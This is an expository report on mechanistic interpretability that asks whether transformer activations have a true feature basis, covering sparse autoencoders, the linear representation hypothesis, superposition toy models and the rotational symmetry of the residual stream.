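# Is There a True Feature Basis in Transformer Activations?

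## What a feature, a direction and a basis are

A transformer language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, computes with long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how these models produce their outputs, usually describe an activation as a sum of features. One part of the sum might stand for French text and another for an open quotation mark, and each feature has its own direction in the space of possible activations. But a list of numbers can be written as a sum in endless ways. Researchers disagree about whether one of these ways is the one the model actually uses, or whether several are equally good and the choice between them is a matter of convenience.

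### Inside a transformer

A transformer first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (an ordered list of numbers, often thousands of them) for each token. From then on every token position carries one running vector, the residual stream. The model is a stack of layers, and each layer reads the residual stream, computes something from it and adds the result back in. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write one layer as

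$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$. Layers only ever add, so the stream at any depth equals the starting token vectors plus everything that the layers so far have contributed. (The equations leave out layer normalisation, a rescaling step. For a given input, most of it folds into the neighbouring weights.)

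Attention heads move information between positions. For each position, a head computes weights over the positions it can attend to, takes a weighted average of the information there, and adds a transformed version to the stream. The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, works on one position at a time. It computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$, where $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The outputs of $\sigma$ are the MLP's neurons. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the final activation into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine the model's probabilities for the next token.

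In this report, an activation is the vector at one layer and one token position, either in the residual stream or across the neurons of an MLP.

### What counts as a feature

Early researchers studied single neurons, hoping each would respond to one recognisable thing. Some do, but others, called polysemantic neurons, respond to several. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One possible explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions.

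So researchers moved from neurons to "features", a word they use in two senses. As *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) points out, it sometimes means a component inside the model, such as a neuron or a direction, and sometimes a property of the input, such as positive sentiment. It is clearer to use "direction" for the component and "feature" for the property, though this doesn't settle which properties count as features.

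The simplest definition of a feature is a property that people can interpret. This fits how researchers found most known features, but *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes a case that it handles badly. If AlphaFold, the protein-folding system, relied on a chemical structure that no chemist had yet described, it would be odd to say that the structure became a feature only once somebody understood it. The definition also makes the list of features depend on who is interpreting the model, which is a problem if the aim is to find the features the model itself uses.

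One can also define a feature without reference to humans, as a property of the input that the model computes. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, combine the two definitions and ask for properties that are interpretable and that the model computes. The second definition lets in too much. Elhage and colleagues object to calling every function of the input a feature, because "cat" and "car" seem like features while "cat plus car" seems like a mixture of two. Requiring that the model compute the property rules out fewer mixtures than one might hope, because most of what a network does is addition and multiplication, so a network that computes "cat" and "car" adds and subtracts them all the time.

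Elhage and colleagues wrote their paper with a third definition in mind, that a feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. Curves qualify because many kinds of vision models develop neurons that detect them, but "cat plus car" presumably does not. They concede that the definition is slightly circular. Another problem is that it defines one model's features in terms of a larger model that usually nobody has trained.

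Even with more neurons, a network might not give each feature its own neuron. Bricken and colleagues tried to eliminate superposition by training with very few neurons active at a time, but the neurons remained polysemantic. They explain this result with an example of a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average prediction loss is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.8$; if it fires for two, the loss falls to $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$. Training therefore pushes the neuron toward firing for two features. A defender of the third definition can answer that a network with one neuron for four features isn't "sufficiently large". That seems fair, but the definition then depends on how networks much larger than any that anyone has checked would behave.

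### The linear representation hypothesis

A direction is a vector of length one. An activation's component along a direction is how much of that direction the activation contains. It equals the dot product of the two vectors, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products.

The linear representation hypothesis holds, roughly, that models store features along directions. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, split it into two claims that earlier work had tended to run together. According to the claim they call linear representation, an activation is a sum of feature vectors:

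$$h(x) = z_1(x)\,a_1 + z_2(x)\,a_2 + \dots + z_m(x)\,a_m .$$

Here the number $z_i(x)$ measures how strongly feature $i$ is present in the text $x$, and $a_i$ is the vector that the feature contributes. The features may be complicated functions of the text, but the step from features to activation is linear. According to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), this linearity means that features combine by addition and that a more intense feature contributes a longer vector.

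The other claim, linear accessibility, is that each feature has a probe vector $b_i$ whose dot product with the activation equals $z_i(x)$, up to a small error. A later layer could then read the feature in one step.

Substituting the sum into the reading shows why these are different claims. The probe for feature $i$ returns $\sum_j z_j\,(b_i \cdot a_j)$, so it works if $b_i \cdot a_i$ is 1 and $b_i \cdot a_j$ is close to zero for every other feature. $b_i$ doesn't have to point the same way as $a_i$. If "cat" adds $(1, 0)$ and "happy" adds $(0.6, 0.8)$, the vector that reads "cat" without error is $(1, -0.75)$, because its dot product with the "happy" vector is $0.6 - 0.6 = 0$. It points about 37 degrees away from the vector that writes "cat", so "the direction for cat" could mean either vector, even with only two features in two dimensions. With more features than dimensions, the overlaps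 no longer all cancel, and some false signal, or interference, remains in the readings. Garg and colleagues prove that linear accessibility is the more demanding claim.

A probe can also detect a property that isn't one of the components making up an activation. An example in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of Anthropic research posts, is a code whose units each stand for a colour and shape together. If four neurons stand for red square, red circle, blue square and blue circle, the probe $(1, 1, 0, 0)$ detects red perfectly, even though the code has no separate component for red. A successful probe therefore shows that information is available along a direction, but it is weak evidence that the model built the activation out of that direction.

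Barez and colleagues also distinguish a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one, and treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. The weak version, that some concepts have linear directions, has good support, but the strong version, that activations as a whole are sums of such directions, faces several counterexamples. One set of directions could account for everything in an activation only if something close to the strong version were true.

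### Why "basis" is the wrong word

A basis of a space is a set of vectors that can be scaled and added to produce every point in the space in exactly one way. It has as many vectors as the space has dimensions. For example, the directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ are a basis of the plane. The activation $(1, 1)$ is the first plus the second, and no other combination of the two produces it.

If we add a third direction, $(0.707, 0.707)$, halfway between the first two, we can write the same activation in more than one way. It is still the sum of the first two directions, but it is also 1.414 times the third, or 0.293 times the first plus 0.293 times the second plus 1 times the third. Infinitely many other combinations also work. A set like this, with more vectors than dimensions, is called an overcomplete set or frame. Bricken and colleagues use the common phrase "overcomplete basis", but the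 two words contradict each other, because a basis gives each vector exactly one description.

Describing an activation requires choosing a set of directions and, if the set is overcomplete, choosing the amount of each direction. The choice of set remains even when the set is a basis in the strict sense. For example, rotating the axes by 45 degrees turns $(1, 1)$ into $(1.414, 0)$, which is an equally exact description. We cannot choose between the two descriptions from a single activation alone, so any argument for one set of directions needs further evidence, such as a pattern across many activations or a fact about the network.

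### Sparse autoencoders and the tests of a direction

The extra ingredient that researchers reach for most often is sparsity, the assumption that only a few features are present in any one piece of text. The sparse autoencoder, or SAE, builds this in. It is a small separate network that researchers train on the activations of a finished model, and it has two halves:

$$f(h) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,h + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,f(h) + b_{\mathrm{dec}} .$$

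The encoder turns an activation $h$ into a longer list of numbers $f(h)$, most of them zero. The decoder multiplies each of these numbers by a learned direction (a column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$) and adds up the results to rebuild the activation. The directions together form the dictionary, and one entry of it is a latent. Whether a latent matches a feature of the model is an open question, which is why it has a name of its own. In the standard version, training minimises

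$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i(h)| .$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty. $\lambda$ sets how much error to accept in exchange for a shorter description. The penalty adds up the sizes of the active latents. Counting them would be more natural, but a count almost never changes when the weights change slightly, so it provides no useful gradient for training. Researchers also fix the decoder directions at length one, because otherwise the SAE could lower its penalty by shrinking the latents and lengthening the directions to match, without becoming sparser.

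Take the three directions from before as a dictionary. Both recipes for $(1, 1)$ rebuild it perfectly, but the penalty is $2\lambda$ with the first two directions and $1.414\lambda$ with the third. The loss is therefore lower with the third, even if the model made the activation by adding the other two. The formula has no term for how the model produced $h$ or what it does with $h$ afterwards. Bricken and colleagues see this as an advantage, because a latent's effect on the model's output can then serve as an independent check. They also chose the SAE partly because its encoder is only about as powerful as an MLP layer, whereas more powerful dictionary-learning methods might recover features that the model itself can't read. Their experiments used a model with 512 neurons, dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents, and 8 billion activations.

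Other techniques start from a particular property or direction. Probing trains a simple classifier, usually linear, to predict a property from activations. Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activation while the model runs, to see how the output changes. Ablation removes the activation's component along a direction. Swapping replaces an activation, or its component along a direction, with the one the model computed on a different prompt.

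The last three change the computation, so they can show that a direction affects what the model does, but not that it is the only direction that does. As Barez and colleagues note, a direction that steers a model toward or away from refusing requests may be only part of how the model represents refusal.

### What a "true" set could be

People who ask for a model's true features may want different things, one of which is the set of directions that the architecture favours. Elhage and colleagues call a basis privileged when something in the network treats its axes differently from other directions. An MLP's neurons form a privileged basis because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. The residual stream's axes have no such obvious distinction, since one can transform the stream's coordinates, apply the inverse to the weights that read from it, and get a model that behaves identically.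 A privileged basis makes features more likely to line up with its axes but does not guarantee that they will.

The true set could also be defined as the features that generated the activations. This is clear in toy networks, where experimenters make up the features and feed them in. Nobody has such a list for a real language model, and its existence is a hypothesis. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) postulate a dictionary of "atomic" features from which every activation is an exact, sparse sum. They prove that if such a dictionary exists, and if texts combine its features in enough different ways, no other dictionary of the same size and sparsity describes the activations exactly. They acknowledge that this does not show that the atoms exist, and that a sceptic could take such a strong conclusion as evidence against the premise.

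A third reading defines features by how the model uses its activations. *activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a 2025 post from Apollo Research, distinguishes features of the activations, which capture statistical patterns in them, from features of the model, which its computations use. Suppose a model represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and its later layers use colour and shape independently. The model's features are then colour and shape, and each object requires two active features. An SAE with four latents will instead learn the four combinations, because then each object requires only one active latent. The post also warns that activations contain patterns from the data that the model never uses, and a method that examines only activations may report those as features too.

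Last, someone might mean the features that a model can report. If a direction disposes the model to say "French", that is a reason to count it as one of the model's concepts, and the reason doesn't apply to a direction the model can't name. But a set of features chosen this way would omit anything the model computes with but cannot put into words, and models' self-reports are inconsistent. Barez and colleagues describe experiments in which models sometimes detected a concept that researchers had injected into their activations. In another experiment they describe, models predicted their own sampling temperature (the setting for how random their word choice is) no better than they predicted that of other models.

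Leask and colleagues offer a standard that applies under any of these readings. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique (no variant is equally good), complete (it leaves out no necessary feature) and atomic (no member divides into smaller units). The three directions in the plane are not atomic, because the halfway direction is a sum of the other two. Without it, the remaining pair is complete, but the same pair turned by 45 degrees would do just as well, so neither is unique unless something about the model favors one pair over the other. Leask and colleagues moved latents between SAEs of different sizes and trained SAEs on the dictionaries of other SAEs. They concluded that SAEs do not find canonical units, and they are unsure whether such units exist.

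A set of features could also be exactly the features a model uses and still not be atomic. If one part of a network reads "blue" and another reads "blue square" as a single feature, the model uses both, but "blue square" can be broken down further.

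## How superposition fits more features than dimensions

According to the superposition hypothesis, a network can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are only roughly at right angles. This makes the features interfere with each other, but the hypothesis holds that representing more features is worth the interference when features are sparse, because sparse features are rarely present and so rarely interfere. Elhage and colleagues think of such a network as a noisy simulation of a much larger one in which every feature has its own neuron.

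If the superposition hypothesis is right, a model has more features than dimensions, so no basis in the strict sense can contain them all. Any true set of features would have to be overcomplete.

### The toy model

Elhage and colleagues wanted to know whether a trained network can do this at all. To check, they had to know what the features were, so they made them up. Each input $x$ is a list of $m$ numbers, one per feature. A feature is active with probability $p$, in which case its strength is a random number between 0 and 1, and otherwise it is zero. The network squeezes the list into $d$ numbers, with $d$ smaller than $m$, and then tries to rebuild it:

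$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^T h + b) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^T W x + b).$$

Column $W_i$ of the matrix is the vector that feature $i$ writes into $h$, and the same vector reads the feature back out. The bias $b$ adds a constant to each reading before the ReLU turns negative readings into zero. Training minimises

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2,$$

where the importance $I_i$ sets how much an error in feature $i$ costs.

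Without the ReLU, superposition never pays. The loss of the purely linear network behaves like

$$\sum_i I_i\,(1 - \lVert W_i\rVert^2)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} I_j\,(W_j \cdot W_i)^2 .$$

The first sum falls when the network represents more features, and the second rises when their vectors overlap. For a linear network, the best compromise is always to keep the $d$ most important features at right angles and drop the rest. A ReLU changes this balance because negative interference adds no error when only one feature is active. For example, if an absent feature reads −0.8, the ReLU corrects it to zero. A negative bias can also push small positive readings below zero, where the ReLU removes them.

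In one experiment, the network had five features of differing importance and two dimensions. When every feature was always active, it represented only the two most important, each in its own dimension. At 80% sparsity ($p = 0.2$), it represented four features as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it represented all five as a pentagon. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced the basic results, though the Redwood group found that the conditions for superposition look quite different with other activation functions.

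### Why the change is sudden

The smallest case has two features and one dimension. The network can represent one feature and ignore the other, or it can represent both in opposite directions, $W = (1, -1)$. If the features are equally important, ignoring one gives an expected loss of $p/3 - p^2/4$, because the network's best output for that feature is always its average. With opposite directions and no bias, the network perfectly reconstructs a feature that is active alone. Errors occur only when both features are active and partly cancel, which gives an expected loss of $p^2/3$.

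So the loss from ignoring a feature shrinks roughly in proportion to $p$, but the loss from collisions shrinks with $p^2$. At $p = 0.8$, ignoring one feature gives a loss of 0.107 and sharing the dimension gives 0.213. At $p = 0.1$, the losses are 0.031 and 0.003. As $p$ falls below about 0.57, the better arrangement switches from ignoring one feature to sharing the dimension, with no intermediate stage. Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change, by analogy with freezing water, and they found such jumps in trained networks as well as in their formulas. Tom McGrath of DeepMind found an exact solution for a version of this case without biases. He also found another arrangement, in which the features share one direction with the same sign, that is best when both are common and important.

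With more features the arrangements multiply. For a network with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, Elhage and colleagues measured what fraction of a dimension each feature gets:

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert W_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat W_i \cdot W_j)^2},$$

where $\hat W_i$ is $W_i$ scaled to length one. A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1, and each member of an opposite pair scores $1/2$. The scores clustered at a few fractions, each belonging to a regular shape: $3/4$ for a tetrahedron, $2/3$ for a triangle, $2/5$ for a pentagon. The authors suspect that this geometry is partly a quirk of the toy model.

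Their findings about related features may carry over better. In the toy networks, features that occur together tended to be at right angles, and features that never occur together tended to point in opposite directions. One network had 20 features in 10 dimensions, split into two sets of ten, and the features within each set always appeared together. Each set formed its own nearly perpendicular basis, so inputs that activate only one set would show hardly any superposition, even though the network as a whole has a lot of it.

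### The pentagon worked through

Five unit vectors in the plane are spaced 72 degrees apart and numbered in order around the circle. Neighbours have a dot product of $\cos 72° = 0.309$, and non-neighbours $\cos 144° = -0.809$. If every bias is −0.309, the readings for features at full strength are:

| Active features | Readings of 1 to 5 before the bias | Readings after bias and ReLU |
|---|---|---|
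| 1 | 1, 0.309, −0.809, −0.809, 0.309 | 0.691, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 (neighbours) | 1.309, 1.309, −0.5, −1.618, −0.5 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 3 (not neighbours) | 0.191, 0.618, 0.191, −0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0.309, 0, 0, 0 |

When feature 1 is active alone, the bias removes both false signals but also lowers the true reading to 0.691. The trained networks compensate with longer vectors. With a length of 1.203 and a bias of −0.447, a lone feature at full strength reads exactly 1, but one below about 31% of full strength still reads 0.

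Activating features 1 and 3 together gives a worse result. Their readings vanish, and the only feature that shows up is feature 2, which lies between them and is inactive. No readout could correct this from the activation alone, because the sum of vectors 1 and 3 is 0.618 times vector 2, identical to the activation that feature 2 would produce by itself at 62% strength.

This mistake does little harm if it is rare. With $p = 0.1$, about 3.6% of inputs have exactly two active features that are not neighbours. With $p = 0.01$, about one input in 2,000 does.

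### Why many dimensions leave so much room

A plane has room for only a few nearly perpendicular directions, but in a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are almost certain to be nearly perpendicular. The dot product of two random unit vectors is a sum of many small positive and negative terms that mostly cancel, so its size is typically on the order of $1/\sqrt d$, or about 0.016 for $d = 4{,}096$.

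The chance that two random directions in $d$ dimensions overlap by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $2e^{-d\varepsilon^2/2}$, so large overlaps are extremely unlikely when $d$ is large. A set of $m$ directions has about $m^2/2$ pairs, so if $m$ is smaller than $e^{d\varepsilon^2/4}$, some set of $m$ directions has every overlap below $\varepsilon$. In 4,096 dimensions, this guarantees about 28,000 directions with overlaps under 0.1. Allowing overlaps up to 0.2 raises the guarantee to about $6 \times 10^{17}$.

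There is a floor, though. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, use a classical bound on how small the largest overlap among $m$ directions can be:

$$\max_{i \neq j} |w_i \cdot w_j| \;\geq\; \sqrt{\frac{m-d}{d(m-1)}} .$$

As $m$ grows, the right-hand side approaches $1/\sqrt d$. At most $d(d+1)/2$ directions can reach the bound exactly, which is about 8.4 million when $d$ is 4,096. In any larger set, some pairs of directions overlap by more than the bound.

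Small overlaps also add up. If $s$ features are active at full strength and their directions are unrelated, reading another feature typically picks up a false signal of about $\sqrt{s/d}$. With 50 active features in 4,096 dimensions, the false signal is about 0.11, small enough for a bias to remove. With 2,000, it is about 0.70 and looks much like a real one. So the number of features active at once matters more than the total number of features. Garg and colleagues prove that when only a few features are active on any text, a model can represent exponentially many of them and still read each one linearly.

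How many features fit depends on how many are active at once. In compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse lists from a small number of measurements, $d$ must be at least of the order of $s\log(m/s)$ to recover $m$ features of which $s$ are active. If every feature is active a fixed share $p$ of the time, then $s$ is about $pm$ and grows with $m$. Elhage and colleagues point out that the number of features can then grow only in proportion to $d$. Ignoring the constant factor, the limit is around 22 features per dimension at $p = 0.01$ and around 145 at $p = 0.001$. An exponential number fits only if additional features are rarer and rarer.

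### Storing features and computing with them

The networks so far only store and recover features, so a sceptic could say that the $d$ numbers in $h$ describe this storage completely and that extra features add nothing to the description. The reply is more convincing if a network can also compute with individual features while their directions overlap.

Elhage and colleagues trained a network with 40 neurons to output the absolute values of 100 features. Since $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, a solution that gives each feature its own neurons needs two per feature, so 40 neurons would cover only 20 features. When features were common, each neuron handled a single feature. As features became rarer, more neurons handled several, until all did, and the network approximated the absolute values of more features than it had neurons.

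A logical task allows more exact results. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) considers a network that receives $m$ on-off features, only a few of them on at a time, and must represent whether both features in each pair are on. The obvious method uses one neuron per pair, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, which requires $m(m-1)/2$ neurons. The paper's method connects each neuron to a random subset of the features, with a bias of −1, so that the neuron fires only if at least two features in its subset are on. The average output of the neurons whose subsets contain both features 3 and 8 then shows whether both are on. If they are, all of these neurons fire. If not, a few may fire because of other features, but the average stays near zero.

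The number of neurons this takes grows only as a power of $\log m$. It takes more neurons if the input features are already in superposition. The paper's abstract gives roughly $m^{2/3}$ and one of its theorems roughly $\sqrt m$, both ignoring logarithmic factors. Either is far fewer than one neuron per pair.

The construction needs features that the network can read with a small error on every input. A plane that separates inputs with the feature from inputs without it isn't enough, because the gap between the two groups might be tiny. Hänni and colleagues prove that, in that case, another MLP layer may be unable to make inputs with both features A and B separable from the rest.

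In their setup, an answer only has to be available to some later readout. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, also require the network to output its results in superposition so that another layer can use them. Their network receives features in superposition and computes a list of pairs chosen in advance. The weights have to encode which pairs are on the list. Distinguishing all possible lists of $k$ pairs takes on the order of $k \log k$ bits, and a square layer of $d$ neurons has only $d^2$ weights. With a fixed number of bits per weight, $k$ can therefore be at most on the order of $d^2/\log d$. Adler and Shavit show that the same limit holds for networks that make some errors, and they construct a network that comes close to it.

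With 10,000 neurons, a network can compute at most around ten million features, again ignoring constants. The same neurons could store a number of features exponential in the neuron count. (Hänni and colleagues exceed the limit on computed features because their network handles every pair, so its weights don't have to encode a choice of pairs, and because the readout that picks out one answer doesn't count toward its size.) Adler and Shavit conclude that the number of parameters is a good estimate of how many features a network computes. A language model might have room for far more feature directions than its weights can fill with newly computed features.

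It is less clear that trained networks compute this way. Hänni and colleagues prove that one can read the AND of every pair of features from a wide enough MLP with random weights, and they take this as a reason to think that training could find their solution. The result complicates interpretability, because a probe that finds "A and B" in a trained model may be reading something that was there before training. Adler and Shavit cite follow-up work in which one of their techniques appeared in small networks after ordinary training. By contrast, *Compressed Computation* (2025) reports dense circuits in a small network built for the AND task, unlike the sparse random wiring in the proof. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2026) argues that one toy network that seems to compute in superposition probably doesn't.

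The proofs also rely on interference behaving like random noise. But the directions in any one network are fixed, so the same combination of features causes the same error every time, and errors from several layers could build up. Hänni and colleagues add error-correcting layers to their construction to prevent this. It is unknown whether language models contain anything similar.

### Evidence from trained models

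For real models, Elhage and colleagues could only compare patterns with those in their toy networks. Both kinds of network often have polysemantic neurons alongside neurons with a single meaning. The toy model also predicts more polysemanticity for rarer features. In InceptionV1, an image classifier, the share of polysemantic neurons rises with depth, and deeper layers detect rarer things (a dog's floppy ear is less common than an edge). Neurons in the first MLP layer of transformer language models are often extremely polysemantic. That would make sense if this layer distinguishes what a token such as "die" means in English, German, Dutch or Afrikaans, because each of those features would be very rare.

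All of this is compatible with superposition, but other causes could produce the same patterns. In their 2026 review, Barez and colleagues still call superposition in large language models a hypothesis, because polysemantic neurons can have other causes. Some apparent polysemanticity may not be real. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) argues that the usual measures confuse it with different meanings sharing a word form. A neuron that responds to the word "bank" will seem to respond to both rivers and finance, even if it detects only the word.

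A large number of latents in a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is weak evidence that the model itself has as many features. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), the archived version of a 2024 Anthropic paper, extracted roughly twelve million interpretable features from Claude 3 Sonnet, and Adler and Shavit cite them as a sign that large models use at least hundreds of millions. But researchers choose the size of the dictionary before training the SAE, and Barez and colleagues add that dictionary learning can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition.

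Liu and colleagues measured how superposition affects the way the toy model's loss falls with its width $d$. They retrained the model with a term that shrinks or grows its weights, which let them control how many features it represents. When the model represented only the most frequent features, the way its loss fell depended on how common the remaining features were. The loss fell roughly as $1/d$ for a wide range of feature frequencies when the model represented all the features, with overlaps. They attribute this to geometry, because the loss comes mainly from the squared overlaps, which shrink as $1/d$.

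They then studied four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia) with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature, represented by its row of the unembedding. The average squared overlap between these vectors fell roughly as $1/d$. After they subtracted a constant for the unpredictability of language itself, the models' loss fell as $d^{-0.91 \pm 0.04}$, close to the predicted exponent of −1. For the Chinchilla models, they inferred an exponent of −0.88 ± 0.06 from published scaling results.

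Superposition is close to unavoidable at the output, because the unembedding needs a vector for each of more than 50,000 tokens and the models have at most a few thousand dimensions. The overlap result is also a mild test, because random directions have an average squared overlap of $1/d$ too. The loss exponent is stronger evidence, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that loss also depends on depth, which grows along with width in these models, and they have to assume that depth's contribution shrinks at a similar rate. They also mention another toy model that predicts loss inversely proportional to width for a different reason. These results are good evidence that token vectors are in superposition at the output, but they don't establish that abstract features outnumber dimensions in the middle layers, which is the claim that matters for the search for a model's features.

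### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Lecomte and co-authors (2023) proposed another origin for polysemantic neurons, which they call incidental polysemanticity. According to *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, they found that neurons can become polysemantic even when the network is under no pressure to save space. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, treats incidental polysemanticity as a separate topic.

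Chance at the start of training may determine which neurons represent which features. With random initial weights, one neuron may happen to respond slightly more than the others to two unrelated features. If training favours few active neurons, it can strengthen both responses until the neuron represents both features, even while other neurons are unused. Such overlaps are common for the same reason that shared birthdays are. If 100 features are each assigned at random to one of 1,000 neurons, about five pairs of features will share a neuron.

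The two accounts predict different things when a layer gets wider. If neurons share features because there are too few neurons, sharing should fade once there is room for every feature, and it should depend on how sparse and important the features are. If sharing is accidental, it should continue well past that point and decline slowly. Retraining from a different random start should then change which features share a neuron. Under superposition, some of the same groupings should come back, because Elhage and colleagues found that correlations between features strongly influence the grouping. The accounts also differ on what happens if each neuron is forced to represent one feature without adding neurons. Under superposition this makes the network worse, because it can no longer represent as many features, but if the sharing was an accident, it should do little harm.

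These checks are simple in a toy network but harder in a language model, because nobody knows how many features there are and so nobody can say when a layer is wide enough to hold them.

Polysemantic neurons are compatible with an ordinary basis. Suppose one feature writes $(0.707, 0.707)$ into two neurons and another writes $(0.707, -0.707)$. Both neurons respond to both features, but the two directions are at right angles, so they don't interfere. Together they describe the activations completely, with no spare vectors. If all polysemanticity were like this, an overcomplete set would be unnecessary.

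### The list behind the hypothesis

We can only say that a network has more features than dimensions if we can count its features. The toy model's features are specified in advance, unlike a language model's. The capacity results also start from a given set of features. Hänni and colleagues suppose that activations are sums of on-off features, and Garg and colleagues define features as functions of the text that can exist independently of any language model. These theorems show how many features would fit, given such a set, but they can't show that a language model has one.

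Even in the toy model, the features the network represents don't always match the experimenters' list. When two features tend to occur together and there is room for only one, the network stores their sum, $(a+b)/\sqrt2$, and drops the difference. Someone who saw only the activations would report a single, well-represented feature where the list has two.

The coloured shapes from the Apollo Research post raise the same problem. Suppose a two-dimensional activation records colour on one axis (red is 1, blue is −1) and shape on the other (square is 1, circle is −1). Two different lists of features describe all four possible activations exactly. The first list contains the four combinations, with red square at $(1, 1)$ opposite blue circle at $(-1, -1)$, and red circle opposite blue square. This looks like superposition, because there are four features in two dimensions and the toy network formed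 the same two opposite pairs with four sparse features. The second list contains only colour and shape, which are at right angles, so there is no superposition.

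## Whether the architecture singles out any directions

The network's activations on the coloured shapes don't determine which list of features is right, but its architecture might, if it treats some directions differently from others.

### Rotating the residual stream

The design favours no direction in the residual stream, because one can replace the stream's axes without changing what the model does. Take a rotation matrix $R$, so that $R^T R = I$, and change the weights as follows:

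1. Multiply everything that writes to the stream by $R$: the token vectors and the outputs of the attention heads and MLPs. The stream is the sum of what they write, so it now holds $Rh$ where it used to hold $h$.
2. Multiply every matrix that reads from the stream by $R^T$ on the right. A matrix that computed $Wh$ now computes $(WR^T)(Rh)$, which equals $Wh$.

Every head and MLP then receives the same numbers as before. So does the unembedding, and the logits stay the same.

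For example, suppose $h = (3, 4)$ and a neuron reads it with weights $(1, 2)$, which gives 11. Rotating both vectors so that $h$ becomes $(5, 0)$ turns the weights into $(2.2, 0.4)$, and the result is still 11, even though the second coordinate of $h$ went from 4 to 0.

RMSNorm, the simpler kind of normalisation layer, divides an activation by the root mean square of its entries. This value depends only on the activation's length, which a rotation preserves. RMSNorm then multiplies each coordinate by a learned number, which does depend on the axes, but one can fold these numbers into the next matrix before rotating. LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the entries, which removes the activation's component along $(1, 1, \dots, 1)$. That singles out one direction, but one can build the subtraction into the matrices that write to the stream, which leaves only RMSNorm.

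### Why neurons are different

This trick fails for an MLP's neurons because ReLU acts on each of them separately. It maps $(1, -1)$ to $(1, 0)$. If we first rotate the vector by 45 degrees, we get $(1.414, 0)$, which ReLU doesn't change, and rotating back gives $(1, -1)$ instead. The only changes of coordinates that we can undo after ReLU without affecting the result are reordering the neurons and rescaling each by a positive number, and both keep the same set of axes. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues argue that it only makes sense to ask whether a neuron is interpretable when the basis is privileged in this way.

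Even so, a neuron needn't represent a single feature. The next matrix can combine neurons freely, so the network can identify a feature by which neurons fire together. Suppose neuron 1 fires for Korean text and HTTP requests, and neuron 2 for Korean text and academic citations. If each neuron outputs 0 or 1, a later layer can detect Korean with $\mathrm{ReLU}(n_1 + n_2 - 1)$ and HTTP requests with $\mathrm{ReLU}(n_1 - n_2)$. Two neurons can therefore represent three features. An HTTP request next to a citation would also activate the Korean detector, but if that combination is rare, there is little training pressure to separate the features.

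### Special coordinates in trained models

By design, a residual coordinate is no more likely to carry a feature than a random direction is, but Tim Dettmers found that certain coordinates in large trained transformers take values up to 20 times larger than those in any other coordinate. This is odd, because a feature with a random direction would put only about $1/\sqrt d$ of its size into each coordinate. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) investigates why the outliers line up with the axes.

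They studied a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 residual coordinates. Counting any entry above 6 in size as an outlier, they found 20 to 60 coordinates with outliers in a typical layer. To avoid relying on a threshold, they also measured kurtosis, which is high when a few entries are much larger than the rest:

$$\frac{\tfrac1d\sum_i (h_i - \bar h)^4}{\left(\tfrac1d\sum_i (h_i - \bar h)^2\right)^2} .$$

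The entries of a random direction look like draws from a bell curve, which has a kurtosis of 3. Making one of 1,280 such entries 20 times the typical size raises the kurtosis to about 74. The model's activations had a kurtosis far above 3, but it fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

The three researchers then tested possible causes of the outliers. They replaced LayerNorm with a version that treats all axes alike, and the outliers remained. They also considered rounding errors, since a computer loses precision when it adds numbers of very different sizes. But when they rotated the trained model, its loss of 3.02 changed by less than it varies between training runs.

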